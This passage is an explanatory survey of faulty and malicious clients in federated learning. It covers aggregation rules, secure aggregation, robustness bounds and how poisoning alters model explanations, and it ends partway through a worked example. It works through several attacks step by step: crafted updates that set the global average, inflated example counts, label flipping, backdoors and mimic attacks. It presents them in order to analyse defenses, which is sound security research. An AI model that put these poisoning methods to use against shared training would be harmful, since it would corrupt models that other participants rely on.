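# Faulty and malicious clients in federated learning: effects on the global model and its explanations

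## Background: how federated learning works, how clients can fail, and how explanations are measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals, farms or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) to a central server, which combines them into one shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where a model that predicts the next word learns best from what people actually type, but that text includes passwords and private messages. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*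 (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still describes FedAvg as the most used rule for combining client models.

Deployments fall into two broad kinds, cross-device and cross-silo. In a cross-device federation, the server may draw a few thousand phones per round from a population of hundreds of millions, so any one phone takes part once or never. In a cross-silo federation, a small number of institutions take part in most rounds. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, an adversary with a single client may be insignificant in a cross-device federation but could have an enormous effect in a cross-silo one.

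FedAvg assumes that every client runs its part of the algorithm as written. McMahan and colleagues listed unresponsive clients and corrupted updates among the practical problems of a deployed system, but left them outside the scope of their work.

### One round of federated averaging

A round runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction C of its K clients and sends each of them the current global weights, w(t).
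2. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches and passes through them E times. For each batch b it computes the gradient ∇ℓ(w; b), the direction in which a change of weights raises the error fastest, and takes a step the other way: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b). The learning rate η sets the length of the step.
3. The client returns its new weights, wᵢ, and the number of examples in its dataset, nᵢ.
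4. The server averages the returned models, each in proportion to its data, and the result is the new global model:

w(t+1) = Σ (nᵢ / n) wᵢ

Here n is the total number of examples across the clients in the sum. (McMahan and colleagues print the sum over all K clients, although only the chosen ones return anything. In practice n has to count the chosen ones alone, or the shares would not add up to one.)

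Suppose three clients have 100, 300 and 600 examples and return the values 1, 2 and 3 for one of the model's weights. The new global value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.5. It is often easier to use a client's update, uᵢ = wᵢ − w(t), which is the change that local training made. Because the shares nᵢ / n add up to one, averaging the models is the same as adding the weighted average of the updates to the old model: w(t+1) = w(t) + Σ (nᵢ / n) uᵢ.

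Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not necessarily produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of handwritten-digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. When the two networks started from different random weights, their average performed poorly. When they started from the same weights, the average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this effect, since all clients in a round start from w(t). A client that fails to load the global model and trains from random weights can therefore damage the average, even if its data and the rest of its training are sound.

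### What the server takes on trust

The server receives a long list of numbers and a count. Everything that produced them happened elsewhere, and the formula does its job only if all of the following hold:

- the data are real and belong to the task;
- the labels are right;
- the client used the agreed local settings, such as learning rate, batch size and number of passes;
- the code did what it should, including the code that turns raw data into training examples;
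- the weights that arrive are the ones that training produced;
- the count nᵢ is true.

A client can distort the global model by misreporting its number of examples, without tampering with its model weights. If the client with 100 examples in the illustration above claimed 9,100, its share would rise from 10% to 91% and the global value would drop from 2.5 to 1.15.

To check a client's update by repeating the computation, the server would need the client's data. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) note in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that in distributed training generally, the other machines cannot tell whether a proposed update comes from a correct computation on real data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives the example of a crude error, a preprocessing bug that inverts the pixels of every image. An engineer in a data centre could find the bug by looking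 at the data, but a federated server cannot detect it directly.

One partial substitute is to try out each incoming model on a test set the server owns, but *SAFELearning* (2021), a paper on detecting attacks, notes that the server does not necessarily have one. Another is to compare the updates with each other and distrust the outliers. However, client data are usually non-IID, meaning that they differ in distribution from client to client, so honest updates differ too, and a clinic with unusual patients may look faulty. Distance between weights is also a rough guide to behaviour. Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Space*, stress that models with nearly the same weights can predict quite differently. They propose dropping the central server and letting clients test each other's models on their own private data, which requires more communication and computation.

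The 2019 survey also suggested that cryptographic proofs could show that an update has certain properties, and that phone hardware could certify an update as the correct result of training on pictures from the phone's own camera. Such a proof would cover the code and the returned weights, but it would not detect wrong labels, because a client can run the training correctly on mislabeled data.

### Secure aggregation hides the single update

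To compare updates, the server must be able to see each one, and there are good privacy reasons to prevent that. In a typical next-word model, some weights change only if the user typed a particular word, so a single update can reveal a person's vocabulary. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the total.

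A small example shows the effect. Let all arithmetic wrap around at 100, and let three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 11. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 20, clients 1 and 3 the mask 50, and clients 2 and 3 the mask 30, and in each pair the client with the lower number adds. The clients then send:

- client 1: 5 + 20 + 50 = 75;
- client 2: 7 − 20 + 30 = 17;
- client 3: 11 − 50 − 30 = −69, which wraps around to 31.

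The server adds 75, 17 and 31 to get 123, which wraps to 23, the true sum. Suppose client 3, through a bug or on purpose, changes its value from 11 to 40. It then sends 60 instead of 31. Both numbers look random to the server, so it cannot detect the change, and the sum becomes 52. The full protocol does the same for every weight in the model and adds steps that let the server remove the leftover masks when up to a third of the clients drop out.

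Bonawitz and colleagues designed their protocol to guard against a prying server and assumed that clients would follow it honestly. The protocol also hides misbehaving clients' updates from the server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* explains that this conflicts with most rules for robust aggregation, which replace the average with something like a median and need operations on individual updates that secure aggregation was not built for. By 2019 researchers had found a way to approximate one such rule under masking, but it was unclear which others would work.

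### Intent and place

Client misbehaviour varies in intent and in where it occurs. A faulty client departs from the procedure or has corrupted data by accident, while a malicious client does so on purpose. The problem can occur anywhere from the network connection to the returned weights. The table gives an example for each combination of intent and location.

| Place | By accident | On purpose |
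|---|---|---|
| Connection | A farm robot with a low battery receives the global model but stops sending its own | An intruder on the network alters an update on its way to the server |
| Settings | A technician enters a learning rate ten times too high | A participant enters the same value to disrupt training |
| Data | A tired volunteer mislabels wildlife photographs | A participant relabels every picture of one species as another |
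| Training code | A preprocessing bug inverts the pixels of every image | A participant trains on a different objective from the agreed one |
| Returned update | A fault distorts the weights after training | A participant multiplies the update by ten before sending it |

The robot comes from *Keep It Simple* (Huang, Sohail and colleagues, 2023), which studied small rural federations and divided client failures into infrastructure errors (a client drops out, or can only send or only receive) and inconsistencies specific to machine learning (wrong settings, poor or mislabelled data). Infrastructure errors can skew the model even though a missing update corrupts nothing. *Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the method's challenges, notes that devices in remote areas drop out more often, which biases the result towards users with good connections.

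Data poisoning means deliberately changing the training data. Its most common form is label flipping, in which the attacker gives the examples of one class the label of another. Model poisoning means changing the update itself. Every data-poisoning attack ends in an altered update, so model poisoning can achieve anything that data poisoning can. The 2019 survey conjectures that model poisoning is strictly stronger, but notes that many more clients may be able to corrupt their data than to rewrite their updates. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. A targeted or backdoor attack changes the model's output on a few inputs, for example so that it classifies green cars as birds, and is much harder to notice because overall accuracy stays the same.

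Theorists usually treat faulty and malicious clients as one worst case, the Byzantine client, which may send anything to the server. Blanchard and colleagues count stalled processes and biased data among the practical causes, and *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) adds software bugs, hardware defects and hacked machines. Yet the Byzantine clients in Blanchard and colleagues' mathematical model know the server's rule and every other client's updates, and can coordinate, which fits a very capable attacker but not a bug. A proof that a rule withstands f Byzantine clients also covers f faulty ones, provided its other assumptions hold. However, a proof that one Byzantine client can wreck the model gives little indication of what an ordinary bug will do.

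Terminology varies across this literature. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020) calls clients honest even when they behave faultily, because they mean no harm. For measuring the damage from faults, it is more useful to call a client honest only if it runs the agreed procedure correctly on its own correctly labelled data.

### The same update from an accident and an attack

A client's update doesn't show whether an error was deliberate. A client whose label file swaps two classes by mistake sends the same update as one that swaps them on purpose, if both have the same images, settings and random seed. Huang and colleagues make the same point about misconfigured settings, which may be malicious or accidental.

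A programming mistake can also produce the same update as sign flipping, one of the standard attacks that Konstantin and colleagues simulate, in which the client reverses the direction of what it sends. If a programmer types a plus where the training step should have a minus, then after a single step on a single batch the client sends +η∇ℓ instead of −η∇ℓ. An attacker who flips the sign of the correct update sends exactly the same thing. After several steps the two updates differ, because the buggy client computes each new gradient at a point further up the slope, but both still push the model in the wrong direction.

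Some attacks, however, have no plausible accidental equivalent. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) tests one in which the malicious clients take the average of the honest updates and shift each weight by a chosen number of standard deviations, so the result stays within the normal spread. No bug would do that round after round. Roughly speaking, a capable attacker can imitate any fault, so an attacker with the same access could do at least as much harm as a given fault does, and possibly more.

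Experiments that compare accidental and deliberate failures seldom match the two conditions exactly. In the same 2026 paper, the accidental condition corrupts the data of 30% of the clients by replacing 50% or 80% of their labels with random wrong ones. In the deliberate condition, 20% of the clients consistently relabel class 1 as class 0. The conditions therefore differ in the number of bad clients and the pattern of errors, as well as in the supposed intent. The pattern probably matters a good deal, because random errors pull the model in many directions while a consistent swap always pulls it in one. Accidental errors can be just as consistent, as with the muddled label file.

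### Three attribution methods

An attribution is an explanation that scores how much each input feature, or each region of an image, contributed to one prediction. Few studies connect such explanations with federated training. *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 37 studies from 2019 to April 2023 that deal with both, and found only one that explicitly measured how federated learning affects the explanations. Three methods recur in the work on faulty and malicious clients.

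*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, a method for explaining the predictions of image models with convolutional layers. These layers slide small filters across an image and record where each filter responds, producing one feature map per filter. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the model's score for one class depends on each feature map in the last convolutional layer. It then adds up the maps, weighted by that dependence, and keeps only the positive values, which gives a coarse heat map of the regions that support the class. In the experiments of a shorter paper, also titled *Grad-CAM* (2016), explanations of this kind helped untrained people identify the stronger of two networks even when both made identical predictions. Models that make the same predictions can therefore have different explanations.

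Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′, often a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, collects the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the change in each feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In practice the integral is approximated by a sum, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring it within about 5% of the exact value. The choice of baseline is a matter of judgement. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes two properties that are useful for comparing models. First, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they account for the whole difference in output. Second, two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores, even if their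 weights differ. So if a clean and a poisoned model get different scores for the same input and baseline, and the numerical error is small, the two models compute different functions.

SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory to score each feature by its average contribution to a prediction over all possible orders of adding the features. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk as 0.5 with no features, 0.7 with age alone, 0.6 with blood pressure alone and 0.9 with both. Age adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. Blood pressure adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its score is 0.15, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 0.4. With many features there are too many orders to compute, so SHAP software approximates the scores. It also has to fill in values for the features left out, usually from a set of background data. In a federation each client has different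 background data, so the same global model can get different SHAP scores for the same patient at two hospitals even when neither is faulty or malicious.

### Measures for comparing and testing attributions

Some measures compare two attribution maps. Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from image processing. It slides a small window over both maps and compares the mean, the variance and the covariance of the values inside:

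SSIM(a, b) = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂))

Here μ is a mean, σ² is a variance, σ_ab is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1, unrelated ones score near 0, and negative values mean one map is bright where the other is dark.

The overlap of the most important regions depends only on which pixels score highest in each map. It is computed by selecting the top part of each map, say the highest 10% of pixels, and dividing the number of pixels in both selections by the number in at least one. For the four-pixel maps (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), selecting the top two pixels in each gives one shared pixel out of three, so the overlap is 1/3. The covariance of these maps is zero, so their SSIM over one window is close to 0. The two measures can therefore give quite different impressions of the same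 pair. Some overlap also occurs by chance. Two random selections of 10% of the pixels have an expected overlap of about 0.05, and two random halves about 0.33.

Deletion tests need only one map and the model it explains. They remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls, which is called the explanation's comprehensiveness. The average fall over several amounts of deletion is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Suppose a model's confidence drops from 90% to 70%, 50% and 45% after deletion of the top 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels. The falls are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.45, with a mean of 0.35. (Some authors also count the intact image as a step with a fall of zero, which lowers the mean to 0.26, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.) If deleting the same numbers of random pixels produced an average fall of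 only 0.05, the map does identify pixels that the model uses. A weakness of these tests is that images with deleted pixels look unlike anything in the training data, which may itself cause part of the fall.

### Faithfulness and agreement with a reference

These measures use two different standards for a good explanation. Deletion tests try to measure faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what its own model relies on. SSIM and region overlap measure agreement with a reference, which is how similar the attribution is to the one a clean model gives for the same input.

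Explanations of a clean model and a poisoned model can disagree completely even when both are faithful. Suppose a clean model detects disease in an X-ray from a lesion, f(x) = x₁, and a poisoned model detects it from a mark that the attacker added to the diseased images, f(x) = x₂. On an image with both the lesion and the mark (x₁ = x₂ = 1), each model outputs 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the scores (1, 0) for the clean model and (0, 1) for the poisoned one. Both explanations are correct because each assigns the whole score to the feature its model uses. A faithful explanation should change when the model comes to rely on different features, so a fall in agreement does not by itself show that the explanation is wrong.

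To show that poisoning has damaged the explanation as well as the model, a study would also need to find lower faithfulness. However, a poisoned model is often less confident in its predictions. If its confidence starts at 0.55, no deletion can lower it by more than 0.55, so the AOPC may shrink even though the map ranks the pixels as well as before. Comparing each model's score with the score for random deletion on the same model helps account for this.

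A comparison of explanation maps from a clean and a poisoned model has to use the same class for both. If each map explains its own model's predicted class and the predictions differ, the maps will differ for that reason alone. Training is also partly random, so two clean models trained from different seeds will not produce identical maps. An SSIM of 0.7 between a clean and a poisoned model is therefore hard to interpret without the SSIM between two clean models, since 0.7 is far below a baseline of 0.95 but close to one of 0.72.

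High agreement does not prove that a model is sound either. An attacker who can shape the model may be able to keep its heat maps close to those of the clean model while its predictions depend on something other than what the maps highlight. Only a test of faithfulness could then expose the problem.

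## Theory: how far one client can move the global model and its explanations

If the server averages the clients' updates, one client can move the global model to any point it chooses. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for FedAvg and every other rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero factor and adds up the results. Theorists have since proposed many replacements for the average and proved limits on the harm that bad clients can do under them. Those limits apply to the model's weights or its loss (its average error on the training task), and a model can stay within a limit on its loss while its explanations change completely.

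All K clients take part in every round, and f of them are Byzantine, a share of δ = f/K. The model has d weights.

### One client can set the average

Suppose the server computes F = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λ_K u_K, where uᵢ is the update of client i and no λᵢ is zero. In FedAvg, λᵢ is the client's share of the data. Let client K be Byzantine, and let U be the result it wants. It sends

u_K = (U − λ₁u₁ − … − λ_{K−1}u_{K−1}) / λ_K

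When the server multiplies this by λ_K and adds the other terms, everything except U cancels, so F = U. The server could prevent this by setting λ_K to zero, but only if it knew which client was Byzantine. Other fixed values don't help, because the client divides by λ_K whatever its value.

Suppose five clients with equal shares train a model with one weight. Four honest clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a faulty one sends −10. The mean is (4.0 − 10)/5 = −1.2, so the model moves in the wrong direction although four of the five clients agree on the right one. The median is 1.0, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/3 ≈ 0.97. If the fifth client is malicious and wants a mean of exactly −3, it sends 5 × (−3) − 4.0 = −19. To stop training, it sends −4, which makes the mean zero.

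To hit a target exactly, an attacker needs the sum of the honest updates, which in practice it may have to guess. A wrong guess has little effect here. If the attacker takes the honest sum to be 4.2 instead of 4.0, it sends −19.2 and gets −3.04 instead of −3.

A faulty client has no target, but the same arithmetic gives the size of the damage. If a client with share λ sends b instead of the correct update u, the average moves by λ(b − u). In the example, the shift is 0.2 × (−11) = −2.2, which takes the average from 1.0 to −1.2. The error in a client's update must be 100 times the shift it causes if the client holds 1% of the data, which is why attackers with small shares often multiply their updates before sending them. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) warn in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few bad machines can significantly reduce performance even when they send moderate values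 that are hard to detect.

### Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

An obvious alternative to the mean is to use the one update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this works against one Byzantine client but fails against two. Suppose a sixth client joins the example and sends 100, which pulls the mean away from the honest values. The fifth client, also malicious, sends 20.8, the mean of the other five values. The sum of squared distances is about 7,841 for 20.8 and more than 10,000 for every honest value, so the server selects 20.8.

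Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, ignores distant updates when it judges each candidate:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update it adds up the distances to the K − f − 2 nearest others. The sum is the update's score.
3. The update with the lowest score becomes the change to the global model.

With the original five clients and f = 1, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 each score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and the update of −10 scores about 240. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so it returns 1.0.

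Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example, Multi-Krum with m = 4 averages all four honest updates and also returns 1.0.

The other two rules treat each weight separately. As Yin and colleagues define them, the coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each weight. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Either rule may produce a combination of weights that no client sent.

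The table compares the four rules. Its last two columns give a coefficient λ (not the averaging factor above) from *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022). The distance between a rule's output and the honest mean is at most λ times the largest distance between two honest updates. The values are for 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine.

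| Rule | Bad clients tolerated | Server work per round | λ, one weight | λ, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | fewer than K/2 − 1 | about K²d | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Multi-Krum | fewer than K/2 | about K²d | – | – |
| Median | fewer than K/2 | about Kd | 0.56 | 10.5 |
| Trimmed mean | at most the number dropped at each end, fewer than K/2 | about Kd | 0.11 | 2.11 |

(The coefficients in the Krum row belong to a slightly altered version, which tolerates any number of bad clients below K/2.)

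No rule can have a coefficient below f/(K − f), which is 0.11 here, so the trimmed mean is as good as possible for a single weight. In the five-client example, its coefficient is 0.25 and the honest updates differ by at most 0.2, so the output must lie within 0.05 of the honest mean. The actual error is 0.033. In a large network, the coefficients of the median and trimmed mean are 19 times higher. Averaging the most tightly clustered group of K − f updates would keep the coefficient at 0.22 for any d, but finding that group requires checking every possible group, and their number grows exponentially with K.

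Krum also takes much more server computation than the median. With 1,000 clients and ten million weights, Krum compares about 500,000 pairs of updates per round, or some 5 trillion pairs of numbers, while the median processes 10 billion numbers.

### Conditions behind the guarantees

For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues prove that the output points on average in roughly the direction of the true gradient, provided the honest gradients are not too noisy. The typical distance of an honest gradient from the true one must be less than 1/η of the true gradient's length, where

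η = √( 2( K − f + (f(K − f − 2) + f²(K − f − 1)) / (K − 2f − 2) ) )

With five clients and one bad one, η is about 4.2, so the condition allows noise of up to 24% of the gradient's length. With 100 clients and 10 bad ones, η is about 20.8 and the limit is below 5%. Making the batch four times larger halves the noise. But the gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails. The proof therefore shows only that the model reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat.

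Farhadkhani and colleagues consider such conditions unrealistic and avoid them with momentum. Each client sends a running average of its gradients, mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ, instead of only the latest gradient. Random errors from different rounds partly cancel, so honest clients' messages move closer together, and the bound tightens because it is a multiple of the distance between them. If the true gradient stayed constant and the noise were independent from round to round, β = 0.9 would eventually cut the noise to about 23% of its original size. Their proof covers any f below K/2. In their image-classification experiments, robust rules and momentum each did poorly against some attacks when used alone. Momentum doesn't help a phone that takes part only once, because it has no earlier gradients to average.

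Yin and colleagues examine how the final error depends on the amount of data. Suppose each client holds s examples drawn from the same distribution, and the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on d, no method can get its error below

δ/√s + 1/√(sK)

The first term is the error added by the bad clients, and the second is the ordinary error of learning from sK examples. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, while the median has an extra term of 1/s. For 100 hospitals with 10,000 examples each and 10% bad clients, the first two terms are each 0.001 and the median's extra term is 0.0001. For 10,000 phones with 100 examples each and the same share of bad clients, the ordinary error is still 0.001, but the error added by the bad clients and the median's extra term are each 0.01. Robust rules thus lose more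 when the same amount of data is spread over more clients.

High dimension weakens the coordinate-wise rules. An attacker who can shift each weight by only 0.01 can move a model with a million weights a distance of 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), under weak assumptions about the noise, the error of both rules exceeds the best achievable error by a factor of √d, where d is the number of weights. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) still recommends them because they are simple, fast and work well in low dimensions.

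### The 2026 analysis of Multi-Krum

Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, although its theory took longer to develop. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, analyse it with a coefficient they call κ*. They divide the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean by the variance of the honest updates. κ* is the largest value this ratio can take across all sets of updates and all choices of which K − f clients are honest. A κ* of 2 means the squared error never exceeds twice the honest variance. No rule can have a κ* below f/(K − 2f), and this lower bound rises steeply with the share of bad clients, from 0.125 at 10% to 0.75 at 30% and 24.5 at 49%.

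For 100 clients with 10 bad ones, their formulas and the earlier ones from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) give the following limits on κ*.

| Rule and analysis | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, 2023 | 0.125 | 6.75 |
| Krum, 2026 | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum with m = 90, 2026 | 0.50 | 2.62 |

The limits favour Multi-Krum, but the two ranges overlap, so they don't prove that Multi-Krum is better than Krum. Multi-Krum's upper limit is also loose. With no bad clients and m = K, Multi-Krum is the ordinary mean and makes no error, but the formula still allows a κ* of 1. When bad clients are rare, the upper limit starts to fall only once m exceeds about 17% of the clients, so averaging only a few updates has no proven benefit over Krum.

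Bareilles and colleagues present their 2026 bound as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, though related proofs came earlier. The 2017 Krum paper sketched a proof for a slower version that runs Krum m times and removes the winner each time. The *Supplementary proofs* for AggregaThor, a 2019 training system, establish resilience and convergence for Multi-Krum itself, assuming that all honest gradients come from the same distribution. The 2026 bound holds for any set of honest updates, including those from clients with very different data.

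The lower limit of 0.50 comes from an example in which 80 honest clients send 0, ten honest clients send −1, and ten Byzantine clients send a value just below 1. The honest mean is −0.11. Because the Byzantine value is slightly closer to zero than −1, Multi-Krum gives the ten honest outliers the worst scores, drops them and keeps all ten Byzantine clients. Its output is +0.11, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

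### Non-IID data put a floor under the error

The ten honest clients at −1 might be clinics with unusual patients. Momentum and larger batches reduce random noise, but not lasting differences between clients' data. Blanchard and colleagues count biased data as a Byzantine failure, which is awkward in federated learning because the unusual clinics may have exactly the data the other clients lack.

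Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measure how much honest clients' gradients differ using ζ², an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean of all honest gradients. They conclude that when ζ² is large, training may be unable to reach the exact optimum, whichever aggregation rule is used.

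Suppose four clients have data that a weight of 0 fits best, and a fifth reports updates that pull towards 1. If the fifth client is honest, the best shared weight is the mean of the five, 0.2. If it is faulty, the best weight is 0. The server receives the same updates either way, so its final weight is off by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases. More rounds or more examples per client do not lower this minimum. If a share δ of clients pulls towards a different value, the same argument gives a squared error of at least δζ²/(4(1 − δ)), where ζ² measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. (For the five clients, ζ² is 0.16 and the formula gives 0.01, the square of 0.1.) The bound disappears if δ or ζ² is zero. It can also disappear when the model is flexible enough to fit every honest client's data perfectly, because all honest gradients then vanish at the same point.

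Existing rules can do much worse than this floor. If 51 clients hold −1 and 50 hold +1, the mean is about −0.01 but the median is −1. Krum also returns either −1 or +1. Karimireddy and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 20 clients on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When every client had a similar mixture of digits, all the rules scored about 98% or better. When the clients' data differed, averaging still reached 98.75%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%, even though every client was honest.

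They also designed the mimic attack, in which the Byzantine clients all copy the update of one honest client. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original, and the copies make that client's data look more typical than it is. With 5 attackers among 25 clients and non-IID data, accuracy was 92.7% with averaging, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum. The same effect could occur by accident, for example if one hospital were registered five extra times under different names.

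The proposed remedy, bucketing, randomly divides the updates into groups of size g, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the group averages. In the example with 101 clients, about half of all pairs contain one −1 and one +1 and average to 0, so the median of the pair averages is almost always 0. However, one bad client can corrupt the average of its whole group. If 10% of clients are bad, they can corrupt 20% of the pairs, and with larger groups the share of corrupted averages soon exceeds what the rule tolerates. With a suitable group size, and if fewer than a quarter of the clients are bad, Krum's expected squared error becomes proportional to δ times the squared differences between honest updates. This is the best possible order of error, although the error is still not zero.

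### When poisoned data can do as much as a poisoned update

The analysis so far applies however a bad update came about. A client that runs the training code correctly on corrupted data can send only updates that some dataset would produce, and this may or may not restrict it.

In the simplest case, a client that follows the training procedure can still move the global model to any value by using a false label. Let the model be a single number w that predicts the same value for everyone, with the error ½(w − y)² for a label y. Four honest clients have the label 1, and the fifth has the label y. The average error is lowest at w = (4 + y)/5, so a false label of −10 puts the final model at −1.2, and a false label of −19 puts it at −3. These are the same values as in the averaging example, but here the client only keeps one wrong label throughout training.

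The result extends to linear models with many weights. For the squared error ½(w·x − y)², the gradient on one example is (w·x − y)x. To send the gradient g, a client can use an example with features x = g and label y = w·g − 1, since w·x − y then equals 1 and the gradient is g. So a client that knows the current model and can choose features and labels without limit can do as much by poisoning its data as by sending an arbitrary gradient. Under these conditions, the conjecture in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that model poisoning is strictly stronger than data poisoning is false.

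When the data are bounded, a client that only flips labels can pull the average only as far as its share of the clients allows. In logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no predictions, the gradient on one example is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label, 0 or 1. Because p − y always lies between −1 and 1, no label can make the gradient longer than x. Flipping labels can therefore reverse the direction of the client's gradients but cannot enlarge them beyond this limit.

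For larger models the evidence is less direct. According to Bareilles and colleagues, other work suggests that data poisoning and gradient attacks are equivalent. They cite *An equivalence between data poisoning and Byzantine gradient attacks* (2022), by Farhadkhani, Guerraoui, Villemaud and others, and later work on turning gradient attacks into poisoned data. An attacker still has to find data that produce the gradient it wants, which is harder for a deep network than for a linear model.

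For accidents, the distinction between limited and unlimited labels is probably more useful than the one between data and updates. Suppose five hospitals train the one-number model on birth weights, and one records grams while the others use kilograms. If the true average is 3.5 kg, the model predicts (4 × 3.5 + 3,500)/5 ≈ 703 kg. A hospital that confuses two diagnoses in a classification task cannot cause an error on this scale.

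### Neural networks and unknown numbers of bad clients

The loss of a neural network is non-convex, with many valleys of different depths and flat regions between them. Convergence theorems for such losses show that the gradient becomes small, which is true at the bottom of a bad valley as well as a good one. The AggregaThor proofs describe how a Byzantine client can exploit this. Its update agrees with the honest updates in most directions but deviates in one where the honest updates are close to each other. Krum-type rules use only the total distance between updates, so in high dimensions the client can deviate quite far in that direction and still be selected. The suggested defence, Bulyan, compares the updates weight by weight after a first selection. It requires at least 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f bad ones, so 100 clients can include at most 24 bad ones.

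A small amount of trusted data can replace some of these assumptions. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove convergence for non-convex models with non-IID data, several local training steps per round and a large share of Byzantine clients. Their server trains on a small vetted dataset to get a reference direction and pulls the clients' updates towards it. The vetted data give the server some evidence about whether an outlier is faulty or merely unusual. But if they contain none of the unusual clinic's patients, the reference direction will not reflect those patients.

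Most of the rules also require f as an input, but a real server does not know its value. Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum*, from a software library for federated learning, requires the number of Byzantine clients. By default it also averages only one update, which makes it equivalent to Krum. Setting f too high discards honest updates, while setting it too low can void the guarantee. For example, suppose a second of the five clients sends −10 instead of 1.1. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end becomes (−10 + 0.9 + 1.0)/3 = −2.7. The median, which does not require f, is 0.9.

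Even knowing the correct long-run share of bad clients is not enough when the server draws different clients each round, because the share in a single round can be higher. If 10% of a large population is bad and the server draws 100 clients at random, more than 15 of them are bad in about 4% of rounds. A trimmed mean that drops 15 values at each end would lose its guarantee in those rounds.

### Limits on the loss do not limit changes in explanations

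None of these theorems covers attributions, and a constructed example shows that limiting the loss does not limit how far attributions can move. In the example, a model has two features that are always equal, such as a patient's height from two identical sensors. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct score is the height. Any weights that add up to 1 then give perfect predictions.

Training starts with weights (1, 0). Four honest clients have no error to correct, so they return the weights they received. A fifth client always returns (0, 1), which also predicts perfectly. Averaging multiplies w₁ by 0.8 each round, so after t rounds w₁ = 0.8ᵗ and w₂ = 1 − 0.8ᵗ. The table shows the result for an input of (3, 3), with attributions from Integrated Gradients using a baseline of zero.

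| Round | Weights | Attribution | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (2.40, 0.60) | 3 |
| 4 | (0.41, 0.59) | (1.23, 1.77) | 3 |
| 10 | (0.11, 0.89) | (0.32, 2.68) | 3 |

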